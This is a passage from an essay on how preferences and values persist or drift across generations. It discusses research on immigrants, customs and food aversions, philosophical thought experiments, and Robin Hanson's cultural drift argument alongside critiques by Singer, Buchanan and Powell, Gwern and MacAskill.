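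Research on recessions, wars and disasters also suggests that people's preferences settle early. In a 2025 review, Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo concluded that such shocks change people's beliefs permanently only if they experience them as young adults. Charnysh puts the most impressionable years at 18 to 25.

A large enough change in someone's circumstances can have a lasting effect on their preferences. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues found that people who received legal title to their land became more individualistic than similar people who didn't, with more faith in money and in succeeding without others' help. The difference was still there twenty years later. After Germany reunified, East Germans favoured redistribution more than West Germans did, but the gap narrowed over time.

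Behaviour can also change quickly because private preferences had already changed without anyone knowing. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues brought together groups of about thirty young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and asked them whether women should be free to work outside the home. Most of the men approved but greatly underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers told some of them the true figure. Of these men, 32 per cent then signed their wives up for an online job service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Five months later, 16 per cent of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives.

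The men only had to change their minds about one another's views, not about women's work itself. So a norm can persist for a time even when few people privately support it. An outsider who counted working wives in Riyadh would have greatly overestimated the strength of the old preference.

Some customs end because people no longer need them. In parts of Indonesia, a married daughter traditionally lives with her parents and can look after them in old age. Natalie Bau found that after the government introduced pensions, women in the groups with this custom became less likely to follow it, and parents in those groups invested less in their daughters' schooling. The change took less than a generation. Much of the custom seems to have depended on parents needing a daughter at home, though they may also have liked having her there.

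### Whether countries are growing more alike

If preferences adapted quickly to conditions, countries that became more alike in wealth, work and schooling should also become more alike in what they value. Some evidence of this comes from Indian states. Atkin measured how much they differed in the share of their food budgets spent on each of 135 foods. This variation fell by about a fifth, from 0.75 in 1983 to 0.61 in 2009–10. Atkin emphasises how little the regional diets changed, but if the differences kept shrinking at the same rate, they would halve in about ninety years.

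Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed four decades of the World Values Survey in 2024 and found that countries' values had on the whole moved apart since 1981, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest, while countries in the same region became more alike.

Differences between countries can grow even when the countries are moving in the same direction. Suppose the share of people who accept divorce rises from 20 to 60 per cent in one country and from 10 to 20 per cent in another. Both have become more accepting, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 40.

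The divergence is hard to explain by persistence alone, because differences that only persisted would stay the same size. Something must have changed some countries further or faster than others. It may have been rising incomes, or the slower countries may have had stronger traditions to overcome, in which case persistence helped widen the gap.

Immigrants' descendants mostly converge with the preferences of the people around them, even though differences between countries can persist. The descendants live under the same laws, go to the same schools and look for the same jobs as their neighbours, whereas countries can trade with one another for decades and still have separate laws, schools and job markets.

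### Which preferences last

Immigrants' descendants all face roughly the same change of conditions, so researchers can also use them to compare how long different preferences last. Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli did this for four generations of American immigrant families. Attitudes to cooperation, such as whether other people are fair and helpful, became like those of other Americans fastest. Views on sexual morality, abortion and the role of government changed most slowly, and religious attitudes were the next slowest. Views of men's and women's roles were in between, with views on women at work changing sooner than views on women in politics.

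Charnysh reports the explanation that people adjust an attitude when keeping it would hurt them. A shopkeeper who distrusts everybody in an honest town, for example, loses business every week. Her views on abortion rarely affect a sale and may matter a great deal to her mother, so she has less reason to change them.

However, Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc found that differences in trust weaken gradually but persist even among immigrants' grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Both findings can be true if trust changes faster than other values but still takes a century to change completely.

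Whether a preference lasts also depends on the neighbours. After the Second World War, the Polish authorities resettled families from what is now western Ukraine in villages that had been German. The operation was so disorganised that it was largely chance whether a family ended up among people from its old region. Charnysh and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed the descendants. Those whose families had been in the majority in their new village were more religious, more patriotic and more likely to vote than those whose families had been in the minority. The majority group also resembled Poles near the Ukrainian border who had never had to move. Because the families were placed largely by chance, this is unusually good evidence that parents find it much easier to pass on a value when the neighbours share it.

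Distrust of doctors can last for the same reason as an aversion to a food, because people who stay away from clinics have little chance to discover a better doctor. Between 1921 and 1956, French military doctors in central Africa forced people to take sleeping sickness drugs that blinded or killed some of them. Distrust was reasonable at the time, but Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero found that where these campaigns were most intense, more people today refuse a simple blood test. In Oakland, California, Marcella Alsan and colleagues found that Black men accepted more medical services from a Black doctor than from a doctor of another race. The difference was largest among men who distrusted medicine and had little experience of it.

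Giuliano also discusses the persistence of hatred of Jews in Germany. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that towns whose people had massacred Jews during the Black Death, in the fourteenth century, were more anti-Semitic in the early twentieth. This pattern was much weaker in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, whose citizens made their living by dealing with outsiders.

| Preference or custom | What changed | What happened to it |
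|---|---|---|
| Indian migrants' taste for home foods | Other foods were better value | About half as costly after twenty years |
| Daughters living with their parents in Indonesia | The state provided pensions | Declined within a generation |
| Distrust of medicine in central Africa | Forced treatment ended | Still present after more than sixty years |
| Distrust of strangers among American immigrant families | They moved to a more trusting country | Weaker, but still detectable in the fourth generation |
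| Anti-Semitism in German towns | The plague ended | Detectable after more than five centuries, less so in trading cities |

The evidence for the short durations in the table is stronger than the evidence for the long ones. Atkin and Bau could compare similar people before and after a change, or inside and outside a place, while the German result depends on comparing towns that may have differed in many ways for five hundred years.

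A preference weakens within a lifetime or two if it puts people at a disadvantage every day and they can see their neighbours doing better without it. It can last much longer if the disadvantage is small, if the neighbours share the preference, or if it keeps people away from the experience that would correct it. Laws against a preference don't reliably hasten its decline. When several American states banned German from their schools after the First World War, German Americans became more likely to marry each other and to give their children German names.

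Refusing snails costs almost nothing in a village with cheap chicken, and nobody who refuses them will find out that the parasite has gone.

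## When a change of values counts as drift

A villager who still refuses snails after the parasite has gone has only kept an old preference. If she also starts to think worse of people who eat snails, she is judging them by a standard her snail-eating ancestors didn't have. Her new standard counts as value drift only if a value really changed, through a process those ancestors would not endorse.

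### Five villages that stopped beating donkeys

Suppose the people of a village have always thought it wrong to make animals suffer, but beat their donkeys because they believe donkeys hardly feel it. A vet persuades them otherwise, and they stop. Their ancestors would have stopped too if they had believed the vet, so the villagers are applying the value they always had to what they have learned about donkeys.

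In another village, people condemn a man who beats his dog but think nothing of a man who beats his donkey. A girl asks what the difference is. Nobody can tell her, so over the next few years the villagers come to condemn both men. Their ancestors didn't care about donkeys, but they did think people should treat like cases alike, so the ancestors could accept this as a good reason to change one's mind.

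A third village comes to pity donkeys because its richest family keeps one as a pet. The ancestors would probably not accept snobbery as a good reason for the change, so it counts as value drift even though it is good for the donkeys.

| Why people stopped beating donkeys | Did a value change? | Is it value drift? |
|---|---|---|
| They learned that donkeys feel pain | No | No |
| They saw no relevant difference between donkeys and dogs | Yes | No |
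| They copied a rich family | Yes | Yes |
| By chance, the few men who taught boys that beating was manly died young | Yes | Yes, caused by random cultural drift |
| They bought tractors and sold the donkeys | No | No |

A visitor would see unbeaten donkeys, or no donkeys, in all five villages and couldn't tell which of them had drifted.

Under this definition, whether a change counts as drift depends on what the earlier holders would endorse, even if their standards were poor. If the ancestors thought nobody should ever question the elders, any later change in values counts as drift, however good the reasons for it. If they thought priests were always right, no change that a priest taught their descendants counts as drift, even if the priest was foolish. Value drift is therefore change judged by the ancestors' standards, and whether it was a change for the worse is a separate question.

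### The nobleman and the founders

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is a corrupted later self.

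Parfit asked whether the older man can release his wife from the promise she made to his younger self. For value drift, the reason he changed his mind matters more. Perhaps he has seen peasants on a nearby estate receive land and lose it to moneylenders within two years. He still wants what he wanted at twenty-five, but the document now works against it. Or perhaps he has spent twenty years dining with landowners and has come to like the house. The young man feared this second kind of change, but the promise stops the older man from acting on either.

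He could have asked his wife to release him from the promise only if his younger self would have accepted his reasons. But a man who wants to keep his estate will easily find such reasons, for instance in stories about moneylenders. Suppose seven in ten such changes of heart come from comfort and three in ten from good reasons. An absolute promise would then give the wrong result three times in ten, so letting his wife decide is an improvement only if she is wrong less often.

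The young man's ideals have a history too. He may have been a devout monarchist at fifteen and later become a socialist because the students he admired were socialists. At fifteen, he would have called his twenty-five-year-old self corrupted. People's earlier values aren't more truly theirs just because they came first.

A community's values can drift without any generation noticing. Suppose its founders vow to lodge any stranger for ten nights. Each later generation finds this tiresome and cuts one night, which seems too small a change to argue over. After ten generations the community lodges nobody and thinks this is sensible. The founders might have accepted the first cut, to nine nights, but they would be appalled that the community now turns every stranger away.

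We learn very little from the descendants' approval of themselves, because they judge their values by those same values. They would approve whether their ancestors had reasoned their way to turning guests away or had just found them a nuisance. It would be more useful to know what happened once the reasons no longer applied. When a community cuts the nights it offers guests during a famine, the famine is probably the real reason if the community restores them after the harvest, and probably an excuse if it keeps them short through a century of good harvests.

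The founders' first reaction isn't decisive either. They might be shocked to find women on the village council and then, after hearing the arguments and watching a few meetings, agree that it was an improvement. For a fair test, they should have the descendants' information and time to think, but not the descendants' upbringing, since that would give them the new values. This test is hard to apply because a founder who spent a year learning about the modern village would also start to pick up its habits.

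### From aversions to values

The way aversions spread suggests a simple argument that values will drift. Practices that people drop soon come to seem disgusting or wrong. People learn values the same way they learn aversions, from parents, other elders and peers. Conditions will keep changing, so people will keep dropping practices, and their values will drift as a result.

Only some abandoned practices come to seem repellent, and most of those involve animals or the body. Writing with a quill pen, for example, doesn't disgust anyone. In the well-dated cases, people often condemned a practice before it died out, and the condemnation helped end it, so the change in values can't have been a by-product of forgetting.

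People learn values and aversions from the same people, but they don't learn them equally well. In the Australian survey of students and their families, religiosity passed from parents to children far more reliably than taste in music did. Views on sexual morality were also among the slowest to change in American immigrant families. An aversion survives partly because people avoid the thing that would cure it, while someone who thinks slavery is acceptable may have to defend that view to people who disagree. The fact that people learn values and aversions from the same sources shows that values can change without anyone having a good reason, but not that they change as easily as tastes.

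Conditions will almost certainly keep changing, but new conditions often lead people to apply old values differently. Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet to help them marry well, and many later mothers left their daughters' feet unbound for the same purpose. Americans already thought it wrong to harm children when they learned that cigarette smoke harms them. In both cases people reversed a practice and kept at least one of the values behind it.

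Horsemeat is the hardest test of the argument because the disgust is strong and the original reason for the ban has gone. A British shopper who felt sick in 2013 when she learned that her lasagne contained horsemeat may have had no moral objection to eating it, and thought no worse of the French for doing so. She may have been angry mainly because a supermarket lied to her, which would have angered an Anglo-Saxon too. Or she may have thought it wrong to eat an animal that people treat as a companion. An English villager in the year 700 could have agreed with that and still eaten horse, if he saw horses only as livestock.

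She might also believe that eating horse is wrong even for people who never keep horses as companions. This would be a new rule, but perhaps a narrow one. We could test how narrow it is by asking her about pigs, which are also clever animals. If she eats bacon without hesitation, her disgust at horsemeat hasn't changed the standard she uses to judge how animals are treated. Disgust at a food is therefore weak evidence that deeper values have changed.

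Disgust at people who eat a food is different from disgust at the food itself. If the villagers come to find people who eat snails disgusting, they may stop inviting them to dinner, then stop hiring them, and end up with a lower opinion of strangers in general. Their ancestors, who fed every traveller, would recognise that as a change in the village's values.

We partly choose how deep a value must be before a change in it counts as drift. In *Old Folks See Culture Change* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson accepts a version of decision theory in which people revise their beliefs when they learn something but never revise their basic preferences. On this view, a new value that a person accepts from her culture must be a means to something deeper, which he suggests could be the wish for respect from the people around her.

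If Hanson is right about that, hardly any change would count as value drift. A man who admired warriors at twenty and pacifists at sixty, for example, wanted respect at both ages. But a reader with graduate training in decision theory disputed the premise in a comment on a later post, *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, saying that the theory only requires a person to use the same values for all the outcomes within one decision. In any case, wanting respect isn't enough for the man to decide whether to go to war. Looking at the standards people cite when challenged and apply to new cases is more useful, because those standards determine how people treat one another.

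### Hanson's argument that modern values are going wrong

Hanson also has a broader argument, which doesn't start from disgust. His index *My Culture Posts* begins with a 2018 post called "On Value Drift" and lists dozens more up to February 2025. *Our Big Oops*, from that month, puts the whole case briefly. Its main steps are these:

1. One person can't easily change a shared norm, such as when people marry, so shared norms improve only when better-adapted cultures replace worse ones.
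2. This keeps norms well adapted only if there are many separate cultures, if badly adapted ones often fail, and if norms and conditions don't change too fast.
3. Modern cultures are few, they rarely fail, and they change quickly.
4. Modern norms and values are therefore becoming maladaptive, and low fertility is the clearest sign.

On his account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change and mostly kept to themselves. War, famine and disease threatened all of them, and neighbours soon replaced any that became badly adapted. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into one culture shared by the world's elites. People now admire activists who change norms, and peace and wealth allow badly adapted cultures to survive.

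Hanson calls this process cultural drift, but he means something different from both random cultural drift and value drift. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a rough record of a 2024 podcast, he divides cultural change into three kinds. In the first, people follow a programme that evolution prepared long ago, such as a way of reacting to crowding. In the second, better-adapted cultures outcompete others. He calls all other cultural change drift, including change that activists plan and carry out over decades. His definition doesn't depend on whether the ancestors would have approved of the change.

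### Whether a culture can correct itself

The need for many cultures and frequent failures is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that in each generation 5 per cent of the well-adapted cultures in a region go wrong, and healthier neighbours replace 20 per cent of the badly adapted ones. The badly adapted share, *b*, settles where the two flows are equal:

0.05(1 − *b*) = 0.2*b*,

which gives *b* = 20 per cent. If change speeds up so that 10 per cent go wrong, and peace cuts replacement to 1 per cent, *b* rises to 91 per cent. A world with only one culture is worse off still, because once it goes wrong it has no neighbour to replace it.

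This assumes that a culture can't recover by itself. If, in each generation, 20 per cent of the badly adapted cultures also noticed and fixed their mistakes, *b* would settle at 32 per cent instead of 91. So *b* depends heavily on how often people fix their own culture's norms.

Norms sometimes change without a whole culture dying out. The Chinese families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet changed a norm that none of them could change alone. People also remember and repeat some ideas more readily than others, and they copy practices that look useful. In *Darwinism and cultural change* (2012), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that different explanations of cultural change suit different scales, and distinguishes three possible modes of cultural evolution. If selection can work on single norms as well as on whole cultures, it is less alarming that few cultures die out.

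Hanson's evidence comes partly from companies. He told The Jim Rutt Show that industries improve mainly because good firms replace bad ones, and that firms' cultures tend to decay even though managers can fire people and could make a fortune by stopping the decay. Rutt, who had twice turned a company around, guessed that turnaround attempts succeed about a third of the time. Hanson suspected that some of those companies had declared success without achieving it. Even a one-third success rate would be fairly high, though, if nations could come close to it in repairing their own cultures.

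His sharper reply, in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), is that rapid changes in cultural norms "are not mostly driven by reason". In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he says that he and others of his age long ago heard and rejected the arguments people now give for recent changes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a new argument persuaded them, but old arguments can gain force when conditions change. For example, the case for women's careers looked stronger once women could reliably decide when to have children.

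In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson listed sixteen possible causes of modern value change and ran polls on how much each had mattered. Doubt about supernatural beliefs came first, with a score of 100. Confidence in rational analysis scored 85, and the view that traditional values no longer helped societies win scored 82. Fashion among elites scored only 44. He concludes that people lost faith in traditional authorities and put too much faith in reasoning. He thinks success in technology misled them, because inventors get plenty of feedback from failed products, while people who reform a whole culture's values get very little.

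The poll measures opinion about history, and Hanson says he would rather have polled historians. If its results are accurate, though, they support his critics more than him. A person who stops keeping the Sabbath because she no longer believes God commanded it has changed a factual belief, and she may still hold that God should be obeyed if he exists. Hanson also observes that causes which only loosened old values scored 2.8 times as much in total as causes that favored particular new ones. But he listed ten causes of the first kind and six of the second, so the ratio per cause is about 1.7.

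A change of values made for good reasons may not count as drift, but it can still be maladaptive. Suppose a couple reason carefully and decide to have one child, because they can give one child a better life than four. Their argument may be sound, but a population that accepts it will shrink. Content biases don't guarantee adaptive values either, and Hanson relies on this. He thinks wealth and peace have let people slip back towards comforts they always liked, such as leisure and travel, which they had learned to limit in harder times.

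### One culture or many

Critics can point to the survey evidence that countries' values have moved apart. Hanson's *World Value Drift* (2024) calls this mildly good news, but argues that the world's elites are probably much closer to the trend in rich Western countries, that other people tend to follow elites eventually, and that the new variety is still far too small.

Hanson's point about elites is plausible, but he gives no figures for it, and the surveys sampled whole populations. Researchers could check it by comparing only the most educated people in each country. If professors in Lagos and Stockholm agreed about divorce while other people in the two cities disagreed, Hanson would have good evidence for an elite world culture.

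Hanson adds that the divergence seems to have little to do with fertility, and he counts this as bad news. It is also a problem for his explanation, because birth rates have fallen in countries that disagree sharply about divorce and abortion. If a shared elite culture were the cause, we'd expect birth rates not to have fallen in the countries that resist it most. Perhaps the shared values that matter are narrower, such as the belief that children need long and expensive schooling. Or perhaps the countries share conditions, such as cities and contraception, more than values.

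Other readers have argued that members of different online communities can differ more than citizens of two neighbouring countries. Another reader partly agreed but replied that these people still live under the same laws. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson borrows the literary scholar Stanley Fish's idea of boutique multiculturalism, in which people welcome other cultures' food, clothes and holidays but not their views on gender, family or religion. That seems to describe much of what people call diversity. Tourists would come to a village's snail festival, but the police would intervene if the village tried to marry off its daughters at fourteen.

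### Low fertility and the long run

A value that leads people to have fewer than two children is maladaptive in the plain sense, unless they recruit other people's children to it. This makes low fertility a better example for Hanson than his others, which include over-regulation and too much spending on medicine. Neither obviously reduces survival or reproduction.

But values can become maladaptive by staying the same while conditions change. Nathan Nunn calls this "mismatch" in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (2022). Parents may have learned to invest heavily in a few children when that brought large benefits, and may keep doing it after the benefits shrink. Hanson's scheme allows for this, since it includes the speed at which conditions change. The remedy for outdated values, though, would be to change them faster, rather than more slowly as with values that have drifted.

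Hanson projects that population and the economy will peak and then shrink, and that innovation will stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would come to dominate within a few centuries. A group of 300,000 people that doubles every twenty years doubles fifteen times in three hundred years and reaches nearly ten billion. If more of its children leave and it doubles only every forty years, it reaches about 54 million. The forecast depends on small groups behaving the same way for fifteen doublings, even though their descendants will have more neighbours and less land, and will probably use smartphones.

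Hanson compares these groups with the early Christians, who he says grew at a similar rate. But Christianity grew largely by converting adults, and the Amish could similarly lose many of theirs. When a reader objected to the projection, Hanson said he had called it straightforward to admit how naive it was. He still thought it more likely than any other specific scenario, but even the most likely of many scenarios can be very unlikely.

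The claim about innovation has drawn more informed criticism. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which a podcaster wrote after interviewing Hanson, calls it the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones that links new ideas to the number of people, but Jones says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, Richerson's co-author, thinks specialised institutions have made science less dependent on population size. He thinks ten billion is a lot of people and would worry more at 100,000.

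In Henrich's model of Tasmanian crafts, halving the number of learners lowers the best learner's lead by 0.69β, whether the number falls from eight billion to four billion or from 800 to 400. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He also concedes that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going, though he doubts it will arrive in time.

### Adaptive for whom?

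People who hold modern values may not mind if those values are maladaptive. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view there is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal Westerners, selection among cultures is working as it should. The losses that worry Hanson, such as less liberty and less innovation, are losses only to people who already value liberty and innovation. The concern could then be stated more simply, as a risk to liberal culture because liberals have few children.

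Hanson confirmed in the comments that this is the idea. He said people who love their culture should want to know that something outside threatens it, just as Romans who loved theirs should have wanted to prevent its replacement. He added that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably do damage everywhere. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that because "maladaptive lineages go away", anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs that line to last.

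This is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't make whatever survives good. A village might save itself by giving up the hospitality that made its people want to save it. The podcaster noticed that we want to protect some of our values from natural selection, but by Hanson's account that wish is part of what makes our culture maladaptive. This conflict may have no general solution. People would have to ask, for each value, how much of it they would trade for a better chance that somebody still holds their other values in three hundred years.

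Values can also last without passing from parent to child. The podcaster suggests that truth-seeking, which Hanson fears a future culture would discard, might survive a dark age in something like monasteries. Monks have no children, but they have passed on their values by imitation for well over a thousand years.

### Moral progress, or a different circle

Many philosophers regard the changes that worry Hanson as moral progress. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that people who have to justify themselves to others must give reasons those others could accept, not just say that an act benefits them. Once they are used to doing this within their own group, they find it hard to explain why outsiders shouldn't count. Concern that began with family and tribe can spread in this way to all people and then to animals. The village that couldn't explain the difference between dogs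 and donkeys was reasoning in this way. If Singer is right, much of the change in values since the eighteenth century is reasoned revision rather than drift.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are more cautious in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think people can develop either a narrow morality or an inclusive one, depending on their surroundings. Where strangers bring violence or disease and food is short, people tend to keep strangers out. Where life is safe and institutions work, they can include more people, though they may go back to excluding them if conditions get worse. Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning something harmless, as when a society gets over its disgust at some private habit and stops punishing it.

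Buchanan and Powell agree with Hanson that health, wealth and peace have loosened older norms. Hanson thinks earlier hardship disciplined cultures and kept them functional, while Buchanan and Powell think it kept people from treating outsiders decently. More historical evidence wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Hanson is asking whether the new norms will last, and Buchanan and Powell are asking whether those norms are fair.

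The independent writer Gwern Branwen doubts that the moral circle has expanded. His essay *The Narrowing Circle* points out that people in the past had serious duties to gods, spirits and the dead, and that modern people have dropped most of these duties. Those who believe the circle has expanded don't count this as a loss, because they don't think these beings exist.

This omission is defensible for gods. Someone who stops sacrificing to a river spirit because she no longer believes in it has learned something, or thinks she has, and her values may not have changed. The dead are a harder case, because everyone agrees that our great-grandparents existed and had wishes about their graves and their land, yet we mostly feel free to ignore those wishes. Perhaps we've reasoned that the dead can't suffer, but that would be convenient for us to believe anyway. The essay is therefore a useful check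 on anyone who concludes that history has been progressing toward their own opinions.

### Abolition and lock-in

William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), accepts that the abolition of slavery was moral progress but argues that it might easily not have happened. Slavery had existed in many societies, and it was still profitable when Britain turned against it. The campaign grew from a small number of people, many of them Quakers, and no other rich country had a campaign of similar size. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, which is evidence against the idea that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

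Nearly every country, however, abolished legal slavery within the next century and a half, which might suggest that industry or education would have ended it anyway. But Galton's problem arises here too. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries to stop the trade, and many countries copied the powers that ruled or outcompeted them. If so, a hundred abolitions might amount to only a few independent ones, and be weak evidence of what would have happened without the Quakers. MacAskill's case seems reasonable to me, but we can't test it directly.

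A change in values can depend on luck and still come from good reasons. The Quakers had arguments against slavery, and how many people heard them depended partly on luck. So we can't tell whether abolition was value drift or progress just from whether it was contingent or inevitable.

MacAskill worries most about lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so dominant that it lasts indefinitely. He thinks a world government could cause this, and so could advanced AI, which could hold the same goals without ageing or dying. Lock-in would stop everybody's values from drifting, as the young nobleman tried to do with his own, but it would also stop people from correcting them. If the slave owners of 1700 had achieved lock-in, they would have protected their values from the arguments that later defeated them.

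MacAskill therefore wants the world to keep many moral views alive for a long time, so that better arguments have a chance to win. Hanson also wants more variety, but he wants cultures to face a test of survival as well as a debate. His *Our Big Oops* considers breaking the world into small, insular groups, and even a return of poverty, war and disease, and concludes that each would do severe harm. In October 2026, he was still looking, in *Overcoming Bias*, for a way to make cultures adapt without mass death or fragmentation.
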